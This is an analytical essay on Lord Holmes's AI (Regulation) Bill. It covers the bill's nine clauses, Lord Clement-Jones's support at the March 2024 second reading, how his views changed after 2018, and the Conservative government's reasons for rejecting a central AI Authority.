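# Lord Clement-Jones's support for Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

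## What the bill would have done

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have created a public body, the AI Authority, to find areas where no existing British regulator deals with artificial intelligence and to make the regulators' approaches consistent. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the bill in the House of Lords on 22 November 2023 and again on 4 March 2025. Neither version became law.

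Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on technology in the Lords, backed the bill. He used to chair the House's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and he advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy. Peers must declare such interests, and he referred the House to his "AI advisory interests" when he introduced a bill of his own, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). Holmes also declared a technology interest when he reintroduced his bill, as an adviser to a firm called Socially Recruited, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

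Both versions were Private Member's Bills, meaning bills introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister. Any peer can table one at any time in a session, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26* explains. Most fail, as Brown (2023) noted in *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* a week after Holmes's first attempt. The main obstacle is time. A bill must clear every stage in both Houses before the session ends, but the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and MPs get only a few Fridays a session for non-government bills. Ministers who dislike a peer's bill therefore seldom need to vote it down. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, told the Lords he hoped the government would take over Holmes's bill "because that is the only way that it will become law" (Parallel Parliament, *All 4 Parliamentary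 debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024*, 2024).

### The policy it would have changed

The Conservative government had published a White Paper on AI regulation in March 2023. White Papers often lead to legislation, but this one proposed to manage without any, at least at first. It gave regulators five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
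- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Each existing regulator was to interpret these principles within its own field. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority would do so in finance, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency in pharmaceuticals. Holmes explains in *AI Bill regulatory capability* that regulators would have no legal obligation to take the principles into account. They also got no new powers to enforce them. A non-statutory team in the technology department, called the central function, was to monitor risks and coordinate the regulators. Viscount Camrose, the minister who answered for the government in the Lords, expected to legislate eventually for a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, after a trial period without one.

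Holmes saw a weakness in this approach because regulators differ greatly in what they can do. He drew on legal analysis from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. The institute found that many regulators cannot demand the information they would need to examine an algorithm or the data behind it. Some areas, including recruitment, have no regulator to apply the principles.

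### The nine clauses

The text Holmes introduced, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, fits nine clauses into five pages.

Clause 1 would require the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority by regulations, and lists eleven functions for it. The Authority would ensure that "relevant regulators" take account of AI and align their approaches. It would review existing law, including product safety, privacy and consumer protection, to see whether it suits AI. It would also track risks across the economy, scan for new developments, and evaluate how well the regulatory framework works, including whether it supports innovation. It would accredit independent AI auditors, educate businesses and the public, and promote compatibility with other countries' rules. Holmes told the Lords that he did not want a huge, do-it-all regulator, and that the Authority would not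 be much bigger in scope than the unit the technology department was already planning.

The function most relevant to the argument about existing regulators is in clause 1(2)(c), which would have required the Authority to "undertake a gap analysis of regulatory responsibilities in respect of AI". Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, thought this provision should survive even if the rest of the bill did not. He had searched the White Paper for a list of regulators and what they regulate, and had not found one. Camrose later replied, in a statement that Holmes reproduces, that the government's papers had not referred to specific regulators because the policy was relevant to a wide range of them.

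The bill never defines "relevant regulators". When Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, asked about this, Holmes admitted that he was letting the word "relevant" do "some quite heavy lifting". He said he meant all the economic regulators and any other regulator in a sector where people develop or use AI. Clause 1 also doesn't specify how the Authority would "ensure" anything. It doesn't empower the Authority to direct a regulator or demand documents, or require it to publish the gap analysis.

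Clause 2 sets out fourteen principles. The first five are the White Paper's, nearly word for word. The others add that businesses that develop, deploy or use AI should be open about it and test it thoroughly, and that AI should be inclusive by design, should not discriminate unlawfully, and should meet the needs of older people, disabled people and people from lower socio-economic groups. The last principle is that any burden should be proportionate to the benefits and the risk. Holmes describes this as putting the principles on a statutory footing, which is true in a narrow sense. Only the AI Authority has a legal duty to "have regard to" the principles, so a regulator or a business would not break this law merely by ignoring them.

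Clause 3 requires the Authority to work with regulators on sandboxes, in which firms test new products on real customers, at small scale and with safeguards. Britain pioneered the idea in financial technology in 2016, and Holmes said that more than fifty jurisdictions had since copied it. The clause still uses the language of financial regulation, such as "authorised firms" and "regulated activities", which fits a bank much better than a company selling software to schools.

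Clause 4 would require the Secretary of State to make regulations under which any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must have a designated AI responsible officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination, and, so far as reasonably practicable, that the data going into the AI is unbiased. The word "uses" is broad, and the clause does not exempt small firms. Holmes replied to concerns about this by saying that the officer is a role rather than a whole person, and that the proportionality principle applies. That principle applies only indirectly, because the minister writing the regulations must consult the Authority, which must have regard to it. Public bodies seem to fall outside the clause, since it refers only to businesses.

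Clause 5, the most demanding, would again require the minister to make regulations. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent and had complied with copyright. Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI would have to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels, and a chance to give or refuse consent in advance. Businesses would have to let accredited auditors examine their systems.

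Holmes presented clause 5 as a way to bring creative workers into AI with their consent and for payment, but the clause allows regulations to treat consent as either express (opt-in) or implied (opt-out). Many creators opposed the opt-out in the government's later copyright proposals. The clause also contains no duty to pay. Lord Freyberg, a crossbench peer with a background in the visual arts, supported the bill but said artists would have welcomed a specific clause on remuneration.

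Clause 6 would have required the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult the public on how best to do it. Holmes called this "probably the most important clause in the Bill", arguing that people will not trust a technology they have had no say in.

Clause 7 defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret that data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of an objective. The definition expressly includes generative AI. Holmes said he had deliberately made it broad and expected Parliament to debate it. Clause 8 allows regulations under the Act to create offences and impose fees, penalties and fines, and clause 9 extends the Act to the whole United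 Kingdom.

### What would have been law on the first day

Clause 9 would also have brought the Act into force on the day it passed, but very little would have changed immediately. The minister would have had a duty to create the Authority and to make regulations on officers, training data, labelling and audit, with no deadline for any of it. The Authority's duties on principles, sandboxes and public engagement could not have taken effect until it existed.

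The bill would have directly imposed only one new obligation on companies. It would have amended the Companies Act 2006 to require them to cover AI in their annual strategic reports and to give the name and activities of their AI officer. This would have applied only to quoted companies, because the subsection that Holmes proposed to amend does not cover others.

The bill left everything else to ministers, who would decide who sits on the Authority, what it can compel, who pays for it, whether consent to AI training is opt-in or opt-out, and which breaches are crimes. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023), called the measure a "framework bill" and drew the House's attention to how much of it ministers could rewrite. After consultation, ministers could change the Authority's functions, the fourteen principles and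 the definition of a sandbox. They could also dissolve the Authority. The committee acknowledged that peers write such bills without the officials and professional drafters that ministers have, but said it applies the same standards to everyone.

Parliament would have kept some control over regulations made under the bill. Both Houses would have had to approve any that created, altered or abolished the Authority, changed the principles, or imposed offences, fees or fines. Those on AI officers or labelling that carried no penalties would have taken effect unless one House voted to annul them. A framework of this kind can keep up with a fast-moving technology, which was part of Holmes's case for it. The drawback, which lawyers noted in Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023), is that important questions apparently go to the Secretary of State rather than to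 Parliament.

### The rejected job applicant

Holmes often tests the existing system with the example of a person turned down for a job by software. At second reading, he asked "Where do you go" if such a decision goes against you. In his *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (2025), the person is a recent graduate who keeps applying for jobs she is qualified for, never gets an interview, and suspects that the shortlisting software discriminates against her.

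A job applicant whom software rejected can already bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010 if it disadvantaged her because of her sex, race, disability or another protected characteristic. But such discrimination is hard to prove. Holmes cites a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped in 2018, which had learned from years of male-dominated hiring to mark down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities. A woman whom such a tool rejected would have a good claim but almost no way of knowing it, because the pattern shows up only across many applicants. Equality law also does not help her if the software assessed applicants poorly without discriminating against any protected group.

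Data protection law gives her a second route. She can ask the employer for the personal data it holds on her, and she can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. She has further rights if software took a significant decision about her with no meaningful human involvement. Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised these rights. Employers may now rely on such decisions more freely, but they must tell applicants about them and let applicants contest the result and have a human step in. Carter (2026) describes the ICO's report of 31 March 2026 on automated recruitment, which used evidence from more than thirty employers and set out what the ICO expects of employers.

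Some regulation applies to hiring software, but no regulator is responsible for recruitment as a whole. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this point about several fields. The legal analysis behind it, reported in Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, found that data protection and equality law often fail to protect people in those fields. The Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* says that going to court is costly and, for many people, unrealistic.

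Holmes cites clauses 1, 2 and 4 as ones that would help the graduate. Clause 4 would probably help her most. It would require the employer to have a named officer with a duty to keep its use of AI free of discrimination, which might prevent the unfair rejection and would at least give her someone to write to. But the clause does not require the officer to answer her, or allow her to enforce the duty. Clause 2 would require the Authority to have regard to "contestability and redress", but this would not give her any rights. Under clause 1 the Authority would examine who is responsible for AI in recruitment and would presumably find that nobody is, but the bill does not say what must happen next.

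Clause 5 would give "customers" labels and the chance to refuse consent, but the customer for shortlisting software is the employer, not the job applicant. The clause would also make businesses allow audits by accredited auditors, who might well uncover a biased tool, but it would not require anyone to carry out an audit. Any fines under clause 8 would punish the employer without compensating the applicant.

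Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence in the Employment and Recruitment Sector* (2024) said that the Authority would address the lack of a regulator to enforce the five principles in recruitment. That overstates the bill, which tells the Authority to find the gap but gives it no power to fill it by hearing complaints or ordering an employer to reconsider. The graduate would get some protection before the decision but no new remedy after it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested an AI ombudsman to support people harmed by AI. This comes closer to answering Holmes's question, but his bill did not include one.

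### The 2025 text

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists the official print of Holmes's second bill, HL Bill 76, under 4 March 2025. Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon, reported in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that the bill "remains the same" as in November 2023.

Other evidence also suggests that the 2025 text is largely the same as the 2023 text. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert summarised the 2025 text in several entries. Its *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act 2025 including establishment of the AI Authority* describes the same AI officer with the same duties, and its *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Act 2025 including design requirements* describes the same small-scale sandboxes. Holmes himself reprinted the 2023 wording in his report of February 2025, weeks before he reintroduced the bill. A year later, *The Urgent Need for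 UK AI Legislation* (Holmes, 2026) still referred readers to the 2023 print for the full text. The year in the short title has probably changed, since it is 2024 in the 2023 print and 2025 in the tracker's entries.

These summaries agree on substance but cannot rule out small drafting changes, so the claim that the two texts are identical depends on Whittaker. If he is right, Holmes reintroduced the bill still without a definition of "relevant regulators" and with the same wide ministerial powers that the Delegated Powers Committee had drawn to the House's attention fifteen months earlier.

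## What Clement-Jones argued in March 2024

The Lords debated Holmes's bill at second reading on 22 March 2024. Twenty peers spoke, and Clement-Jones came near the end, as the first of the front-bench speakers to respond. Clement-Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* began by citing the House of Lords Library's caution that the bill "would represent a departure" from the government's approach. He thought the White Paper timid, so he saw a departure from it as a step in the right direction.

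### From a good start to a "minimalist approach"

He spent much of the first half of the speech on how AI policy had developed. He said it started well in 2017, with an independent review of the British AI industry by Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, and with his own select committee's inquiry. He also approved of the National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan in which ministers accepted that the country had to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. In 2022 ministers proposed principles for every sector, building on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

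The White Paper that followed relied on existing regulators, and ministers confirmed that approach in February 2024, a month before the debate. Clement-Jones called the result "a minimalist approach" and said Lord Empey's phrase "lost momentum" fitted it.

Clement-Jones complained that nobody would be in charge. The government planned a central body of some kind but named no lead regulator, and it expected the regulators to "somehow join the dots between them". He also thought ministers had not appreciated the gaps between regulators, and cited Lord Young of Cookham's speech, which used schools as an example. The Department for Education, the schools inspectorate Ofsted, the exams regulator Ofqual and the Office for Students all have some responsibility for education. Young asked who was looking at the AI products that companies were pressing on teachers, or at software that marks homework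 and exam papers, and had no answer.

Education has several regulators but no obvious one for AI, and recruitment has no regulator. Clement-Jones argued that AI needed "a comprehensive cross-sectoral approach" to make it transparent, explainable, accurate and free of bias in every sector, including those without a regulator. His argument is convincing for recruitment, because principles that only regulators apply cannot cover a field that has none.

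The argument is less convincing for fields with several regulators, which can coordinate without a new law. The ICO, Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority already did so through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Lord Vaizey, a Conservative, cited the forum in defence of the government's approach. In *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, Clement-Jones (2022) had himself credited its members with "great strides" in learning to audit algorithms. But none of the education bodies belonged to the forum, so pointing to it would not have answered Young's question.

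### Certainty for business, trust for the public

Clement-Jones then set out what he called his "cardinal rules". He said that businesses need clarity, certainty and consistency from regulation to develop and adopt AI, and that the public will trust the technology only if regulation reduces the risks. He agreed with Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, that regulation is not necessarily the enemy of innovation. Chandos had cited a representative of the drug company Merck who told a Lords committee that the life sciences industry thrives in countries with strong regulation.

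He had explained the point about trust more fully in an interview from around early 2021, CXOTalk's *House of Lords Member talks AI Ethics, Social Impact, and Governance*. His example was genetically modified food, which he said Europeans rejected because nobody had explained its benefits to society and because it looked like one American corporation was trying to monopolise seed production. He wanted AI to avoid the same fate. The example shows that public distrust can stop a technology, but not that a law would have prevented the distrust. Clement-Jones admitted that he did not know whether a better approach would have changed the outcome.

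The argument about certainty supports legislation in general better than it supports this bill, which left ministers to decide later most of what a company would need to know. Baroness Moyo, a Conservative who supported the bill, thought it put far more weight on reducing risk than on innovation and investment. She feared that the Authority would come to treat innovation as a secondary aim.

### "An important stake in the ground"

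Clement-Jones supported the bill as a starting point for a fuller law. He called it "an important stake in the ground" and, at the end of his speech, "a really good start". He praised the Authority's duty to look for gaps and the bill's principles, sandboxes, AI officers and public engagement. He gave most weight to transparency, meaning labelling and disclosure of the data and copyright material used to train AI, which he thought would be "a major step forward" on its own. He said the Liberal Democrat benches wished the bill "very well", as did the people he had heard defending intellectual property at a round table that Holmes had convened.

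Clement-Jones inaccurately said that the bill provided for "labelling AI-generated material". Clause 5 is about labelling products and services that involve AI. Holmes had explained earlier in the debate that anyone who receives a good or service "where AI is in the mix" would see a label.

Labelling a service that uses AI serves a different purpose from labelling the material AI generates. Under clause 5, a lender that used AI to assess loans would have to tell its customers so, even though they might never see anything the AI generated. A company selling an image generator would have to label the service, but the clause does not require a label on each picture, or require a user who posts a fake photograph to disclose where it came from. Lord Empey had just reminded the House of a television newsreader who discovered that someone had used AI to put her in a pornographic film, and a label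 on the software would have done little to help her.

Later in the same speech, Clement-Jones accurately described the labelling of AI-generated material as one of the things the country still needed "alongside" the transparency duties in Holmes's bill.

### Where he wanted more

Clement-Jones ultimately wanted a set of rules for every sector, graded by risk, and specific rules for fields such as financial services. The rules would apply to AI developers and to organisations that adopt AI, and would be based on common standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring.

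In the CXOTalk interview he had described how grading by risk might work. A voluntary code would be enough for low-risk uses. For riskier ones, the state would specify which technical standards, audits and impact assessments companies must use. It would reserve binding law for uses that could do serious damage, such as live facial recognition, and might restrict where they are allowed and how developers design them.

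Holmes's bill had no similarly graduated requirements. Apart from its general principle of proportionality, it applied much the same rules to a bank scoring loan applications as to a florist with a chatbot.

Clement-Jones said he had taken his model from the 2023 interim report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee's final report, published two months after the debate, only partly supported him. According to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*, the committee thought the existing sectoral approach was right, but that the next government should be ready to legislate if it found gaps in any regulator's powers.

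He also wanted people harmed by AI to have recourse and redress, which the bill did not give the rejected job applicant. He did not say what form these should take, though he noted that the private sector had no effective workplace regulator.

The bill had a larger gap in its coverage of the public sector, since its clause on AI officers applied only to businesses. Clement-Jones objected that neither central nor local government had a way to make public bodies comply with AI standards. The government had promised to adopt a standard for recording the algorithms that public bodies use, but there was still no public register of automated decisions. He had made much the same complaint in 2022, when he said the Home Office appeared to be "still a law unto itself".

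He asked for explicit law on live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and on other ways of capturing biometric data. In *AI Strategy*, an article he wrote before the White Paper appeared, he had already complained that police continued to use the technology without a settled legal framework, although successive biometrics and surveillance camera commissioners had argued for one.

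Clement-Jones wanted artists, writers and performers to have personality rights, which would let them control the use of their voice or likeness. Copyright protects a recording of a song, but it doesn't generally stop someone from imitating the singer's voice. Holmes's bill dealt with the use of people's work in training AI and did not create personality rights.

Finally, he called for international standards. British developers sell abroad, and he did not expect the EU, the United States and Britain to adopt the same laws. He hoped they could at least agree on how to assess risk, test systems and audit them, so that a company could do the work once even if one country made it compulsory and another did not. He thought Britain could contribute through the British Standards Institution and the AI Standards Hub at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In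 the interview he had worried that, without common standards, officials might want to inspect "the guts of an algorithm" before a company could export it. His proposal for standards did not depend on Holmes's bill, although the bill would have required the Authority to promote compatibility with other countries' rules.

### What his committee concluded in 2018

Clement-Jones's history of AI policy left out what his own committee had concluded about regulation. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote: "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." The committee thought existing regulators were best placed to judge how any later regulation would affect their sectors. Holmes, the bill's author, was also a member, so both men had been party to that conclusion.

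The committee had heard from witnesses with differing views. TechUK, which represents technology companies, thought data protection law already addressed concerns about data adequately, and the Law Society thought AI was too new for anyone to know whether the law had real gaps. Chris Reed, a law professor, told members it was impossible to write one set of rules for all AI. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, predicted that companies would stop calling their products AI to escape such rules.

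Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, was among those who wanted a new supervisory body. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, feared that such a body would overlap with existing regulators. Few of the witnesses who favoured regulation could tell the committee which rules they wanted.

Clement-Jones was more emphatic than the report. On the day it was published, he said, "We don't think a special AI regulator is the way forward" (AI Business, *We Don't Think A Special AI Regulator Is The Way Forward*, 2018). He preferred a flexible set of ethical principles that existing regulators would take into account in their own fields.

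The committee's conclusion was close to what the Conservative government proposed five years later, which Clement-Jones called minimalist. The committee differed in asking the government to look for gaps in existing regulation, a task clause 1 would give the AI Authority, and to seek advice on whether regulators had enough money for the extra work. It also qualified its conclusion with "at this stage". Even so, Clement-Jones had himself recommended the basic design of principles plus existing regulators.

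### How his view changed

The change was gradual, and most of it came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A follow-up report by the House of Lords Liaison Committee in December 2020 still pointed to the 2018 conclusion, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *AI in the UK*. But the committee was growing impatient and wanted ministers to stop deciding what the ethics of AI should be and start building them into real systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020).

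In the early 2021 interview, Clement-Jones still said "I am not a great regulator" and expected most regulation to happen sector by sector. His position had changed by May 2022, when he opened a Lords debate on the follow-up report. He recalled the committee's rejection of blanket regulation but said that "some horizontality" was now needed, meaning some rules that apply across government, business and society. He did not present this as a change of mind. In the *AI Strategy* article, he went further and called the case for risk-based horizontal regulation "now irrefutable".

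His reasons were mostly practical. Governments had agreed on ethical principles at the OECD, but he thought Britain needed common rules to put them into practice, particularly on accountability and transparency. Police were using live facial recognition without a specific law governing it, and people had no robust way to challenge automated decisions by public bodies. British companies that sold into the EU would have to comply with its AI Act anyway, so he wanted British rules to be reasonably close to European ones.

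Generative AI gave him more reasons, such as the use of artists' work in training, but it cannot have been what first changed his mind. He also did not abandon all his 2018 views, since rules graded by risk, with detailed ones for particular sectors, are not "blanket" regulation. Such rules partly answer Reed's objection that no single regime could suit all AI. His position changed more clearly on institutions. In 2018 he did not want a special AI regulator, but in 2024 he praised a bill whose first clause created a central AI authority.

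### The case against a single authority

Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, took a position in 2024 close to the one Clement-Jones had held in 2018. She told Holmes she could not support his bill because she disagreed with the concept of an AI authority. She wanted existing regulators to have the powers and resources to hold technology companies to account in their own sectors, and safety tests for the riskiest models. She feared that extensive rules would protect the largest companies from competition, because those companies could influence the people writing the rules. Clement-Jones shared her concern about regulatory capture but did not explain how a new authority would avoid it.

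Lord Ranger of Northwood, also a Conservative, doubted that any single authority could do the job. According to Parallel Parliament, he told the House that the proposed body would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources" to oversee other regulators, assess safety, monitor risks across the economy, promote compatible rules and encourage innovation. He accepted that government would eventually need some kind of body to give guidance on AI. He also opposed clause 5's "health warnings", which he thought would make it harder to work with industry to build public confidence.

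In his opening speech, Holmes had tried to answer such objections in advance by assuring peers that the Authority would be small and would work across the existing regulators (Hansard, *Second Reading*, 2024). He did not return to the point in his short closing speech, so Ranger's question about resources went unanswered.

His description partly answers Ranger's objection, since the bill would have left the Financial Conduct Authority in charge of finance and Ofcom in charge of broadcasting. But a small staff would have struggled to carry out all eleven of the Authority's functions. Clement-Jones had complained that ministers gave regulators principles without new powers, but a small Authority would not have had clear powers over those regulators either.

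Stowell's alternative also has a weakness, because giving existing regulators more power does nothing for fields that have no regulator. Clement-Jones's argument was strongest for those fields. But Parliament could cover them by extending an existing regulator's remit, so his argument supports new legislation more clearly than it supports a new body.

Some Conservatives still resisted a single regulator more than two years later. In a debate that Holmes secured in June 2026, Lord Harper proposed a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles, according to Hansard (2026). Lord Young of Acton objected that more red tape would favour established companies that can afford compliance departments.

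### Support from other peers

Clement-Jones told the House in March 2024 that there was "clearly a fair wind" for the bill, and he was right. Sixteen backbenchers spoke besides Holmes. Stowell and Ranger opposed a single authority and Vaizey doubted that the time was right for an AI safety regulator, but the other thirteen, including several Conservatives, welcomed the bill to some degree. One of those Conservatives, Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate, promised to support it throughout its passage.

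They did not all want the same kind of regulator, though. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, called for a dedicated, unitary and very well-funded AI regulator, which Holmes had just said he was not proposing. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher, liked the bill partly because it would avoid another large statutory regulator, and suggested that Parliament look again at independent self-regulation. He agreed with Clement-Jones about consistency, saying that nineteenth-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of creating separate rules for individual markets and that he did not want that repeated with AI.

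Baroness Kidron, another crossbencher, called herself "a fan of the Bill". She conceded it might be better to deal with AI sector by sector, but thought this would take an enormous amount of legislation. She wanted the principles to cover children's rights and employment rights too. The Bishop of Worcester argued that the Authority would make the government's own plan for a central hub compulsory, and thought the industry rather than taxpayers should pay for it. Baroness Twycross, for Labour, welcomed the principles behind the bill but said her party remained "open-minded" about the solution.

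Clement-Jones hoped the government would adopt the bill, but said he was "somewhat pessimistic about that".

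## The Conservative government's answer and the end of the first bill

Viscount Camrose, the technology minister in the Lords, closed the front-bench speeches on 22 March 2024 by expressing "reservations" about Holmes's bill. He warned that laws passed too soon could be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. According to Parallel Parliament, he still expected every country to legislate once governments better understood the risks of the most capable systems.

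Holmes had tried to pre-empt this argument by asking what anyone would know in twelve months that they did not know already. Camrose did not say how the government would judge when it knew enough. His case for waiting was reasonable for the newest and most powerful models, but weaker for the uses that most concerned Clement-Jones, such as live facial recognition, which police had used for years.

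### A central function instead of an Authority

Camrose rejected the AI Authority in favour of the non-statutory central function, which he called "the most appropriate and proportionate mechanism" for the time being. Part of the function already existed, including a team about to consult on a register of AI risks across the economy. A new steering committee would guide the coordination of regulators. He accepted that the function might move out of central government after a later review.

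This met about half of Clement-Jones's complaint that nobody would be in charge. Officials would now coordinate regulators, but there would still be no lead regulator, and the officials had no statutory powers to give regulators orders. Holmes's Authority would have had no clear power to do so either. It would mainly have differed in being more permanent and open. Ministers could wind up the central function without asking Parliament, whereas dissolving the Authority would have needed the approval of both Houses. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd had argued earlier in the debate that "a small body within a ministry" was the wrong way to regulate AI, because the work had to be done openly.

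Clement-Jones had also complained that regulators were getting principles to apply but no new powers. Camrose said the government anticipated requiring them by law to have due regard to the principles, but only after a trial period, and he did not say how long that would last. This duty would not give regulators the right to demand a company's data. Camrose left the question of powers to a separate review.

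Camrose came closest to agreeing with Clement-Jones when he discussed gaps in regulation. He said the government would work with regulators to "analyse and review potential gaps in existing regulatory powers and remits". This resembles the gap analysis in clause 1 of the bill, though Camrose did not promise to publish the results.

Camrose also cited more than £100 million of government spending to improve regulators' skills and support AI research and innovation. Only £10 million of this was specifically for regulators' AI capabilities, and he did not say how many regulators would share it. The money addressed a concern that Clement-Jones's committee had raised in 2018 about whether regulators could afford the extra work, but it could not give them legal powers they lacked.

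### Officers, labels and copyright

Camrose thought it too soon to require AI responsible officers, even at companies developing the most capable systems. For most uses of AI, he said, the requirement could quickly become too burdensome for the risk involved. This was a fair criticism of clause 4, which had no exemption for small firms. It was a weaker objection to the risk-based rules Clement-Jones ultimately wanted, which could require an officer at a bank but not at a florist.

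The government was considering graded rules of its own, based mainly on how capable a model was. It was consulting experts on possible binding measures for highly capable general-purpose models and planned to publish an update later in 2024. A simple program that ranked job applicants would probably fall outside such measures, even if it treated them unfairly.

Camrose said that no labelling technology had yet been shown to work at scale, both technically and organisationally. He made the point just after discussing deepfakes. Clement-Jones wanted a law requiring labels on AI-generated pictures or recordings, and the objection to that is sensible, because people can copy, crop and edit them. But it does not apply to clause 5 of Holmes's bill, because a lender needs no detection technology to tell its customers that it uses AI. Neither Camrose's answer nor Clement-Jones's speech clearly distinguished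 the two kinds of labelling.

Camrose promised an update on copyright "soon" and was confident that it would address many of the issues peers had raised. He did not say whether developers would have to disclose the work they used in training, the requirement in the bill that Clement-Jones valued most.

Camrose was more positive about sandboxes, which he called a crucial way of helping businesses. His example was an "AI and digital hub", a pilot run by the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The hub was an advisory service for firms whose questions crossed regulatory boundaries. It might give businesses some of the clarity Clement-Jones wanted, but unlike a sandbox, it would not let them test anything.

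### What Camrose left unanswered

The government's approach depended on existing regulators acting "within their remits", so it was poorly suited to uses of AI outside any regulator's remit. Clement-Jones had pointed out that the private sector had no effective workplace regulator. Camrose did not say who would apply the principles there. His promised review might have revealed the gap, but he proposed no way to fill it and no protection in the meantime.

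He did not mention redress, although it was one of the White Paper's five principles. He came closest when he said the government was working with legal experts on who is liable, including criminally, when several companies have a part in an AI system. An answer might eventually help someone decide whom to sue, but it would not have given Holmes's rejected job applicant a cheaper route than a court or a way to discover that software had treated her unfairly.

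Camrose also did not respond to most of what Clement-Jones had said about the public sector, including the calls for a public register of automated decisions, a way to make public bodies comply with AI standards, and explicit law on live facial recognition. He did not address personality rights for performers either. He listed the international bodies through which Britain was working, including the G7 and the OECD, but did not discuss the common standards for testing and audit that Clement-Jones had proposed.

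One of Clement-Jones's complaints was that the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, a government bill already before Parliament, was weakening people's rights over automated decisions. Camrose did not defend the bill in this debate.

Baroness Twycross, speaking for Labour just before Camrose, had quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands". The institute meant that the government could monitor the risks of AI but had not given itself the power to prevent them. The description still fitted after Camrose's reply, because most of the immediate action he offered was monitoring, guidance, coordination and training. Holmes compared the description to the Yorkshire saying "see all, hear all, do nowt" when he closed the debate.

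### How the bill passed without a vote

The House gave the bill its second reading without a vote and sent it to a Committee of the Whole House, where any peer could have proposed changes to any clause. On 24 April, Holmes told the Lords that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak in committee, and moved "that the order of commitment be discharged", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). The House agreed, so the bill had no committee scrutiny.

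Discharging the order cancels the instruction to examine a bill in committee. The bill then goes straight to third reading, as UK Parliament's *Public bills* explains, so it also skips the report stage. The procedure is for bills that nobody wants to amend. As a result, peers never debated the broad definition of AI, which Holmes had invited them to discuss, or tried to narrow the ministerial powers that the Delegated Powers Committee had highlighted.

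Clement-Jones did not table amendments either, so the further measures he had called for in his speech were never added to the bill. He may have thought that a long committee stage would leave a Private Member's Bill too little time to pass.

The government's silence at this stage did not imply consent. A single objection, from a minister or anyone else, would have prevented the discharge, but it would only have sent the House into committee, not stopped the bill. The Lords also rarely vote on a Private Member's Bill at second reading, according to the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019), and opponents there do not generally talk such bills out as MPs do.

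Ministers could also expect the bill to fail in the Commons, where an MP would have had to adopt it. Bills from the Lords often arrive late and queue behind those that MPs have introduced. According to official figures on Parallel Parliament, peers introduced 338 Private Members' Bills from the 2016–17 session to part of the one that began in 2022. Of these, 33 reached the Commons and two became law.

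Money was another obstacle. A bill that involves new public spending needs a money resolution in the Commons, which only the government can move. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* notes that this power can act as a veto. At third reading the Lords made a routine "privilege amendment" to Holmes's bill, adding words stating that it would not impose any charge on public funds. Such amendments respect the Commons' control of public money, and MPs normally remove the words if they want to pass the bill. An AI Authority with staff would presumably have needed public money, so Holmes would have needed ministers' help to get the bill through the Commons.

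### Third reading

On 10 May, Camrose told the House that "the Government do not support the Bill", according to Parallel Parliament. He said new law remained possible, but the non-statutory approach was "still the right one for now".

He reported some progress. Regulators had published the AI plans the government had asked for by the end of April, and these had been available together on a government web page since 1 May. The advisory hub had opened on 22 April with up to £2 million of funding. The government had also announced a new offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. The offence directly addressed the kind of harm done to the newsreader Lord Empey had described at second reading.

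None of this dealt with redress, which Holmes raised again. He said some areas had no competent law or regulator for AI decisions, and "thus, there is no right of redress". That was too sweeping, because equality and data protection law give some people a claim. But Camrose, who spoke after him, again did not say how people without a suitable regulator could challenge a decision.

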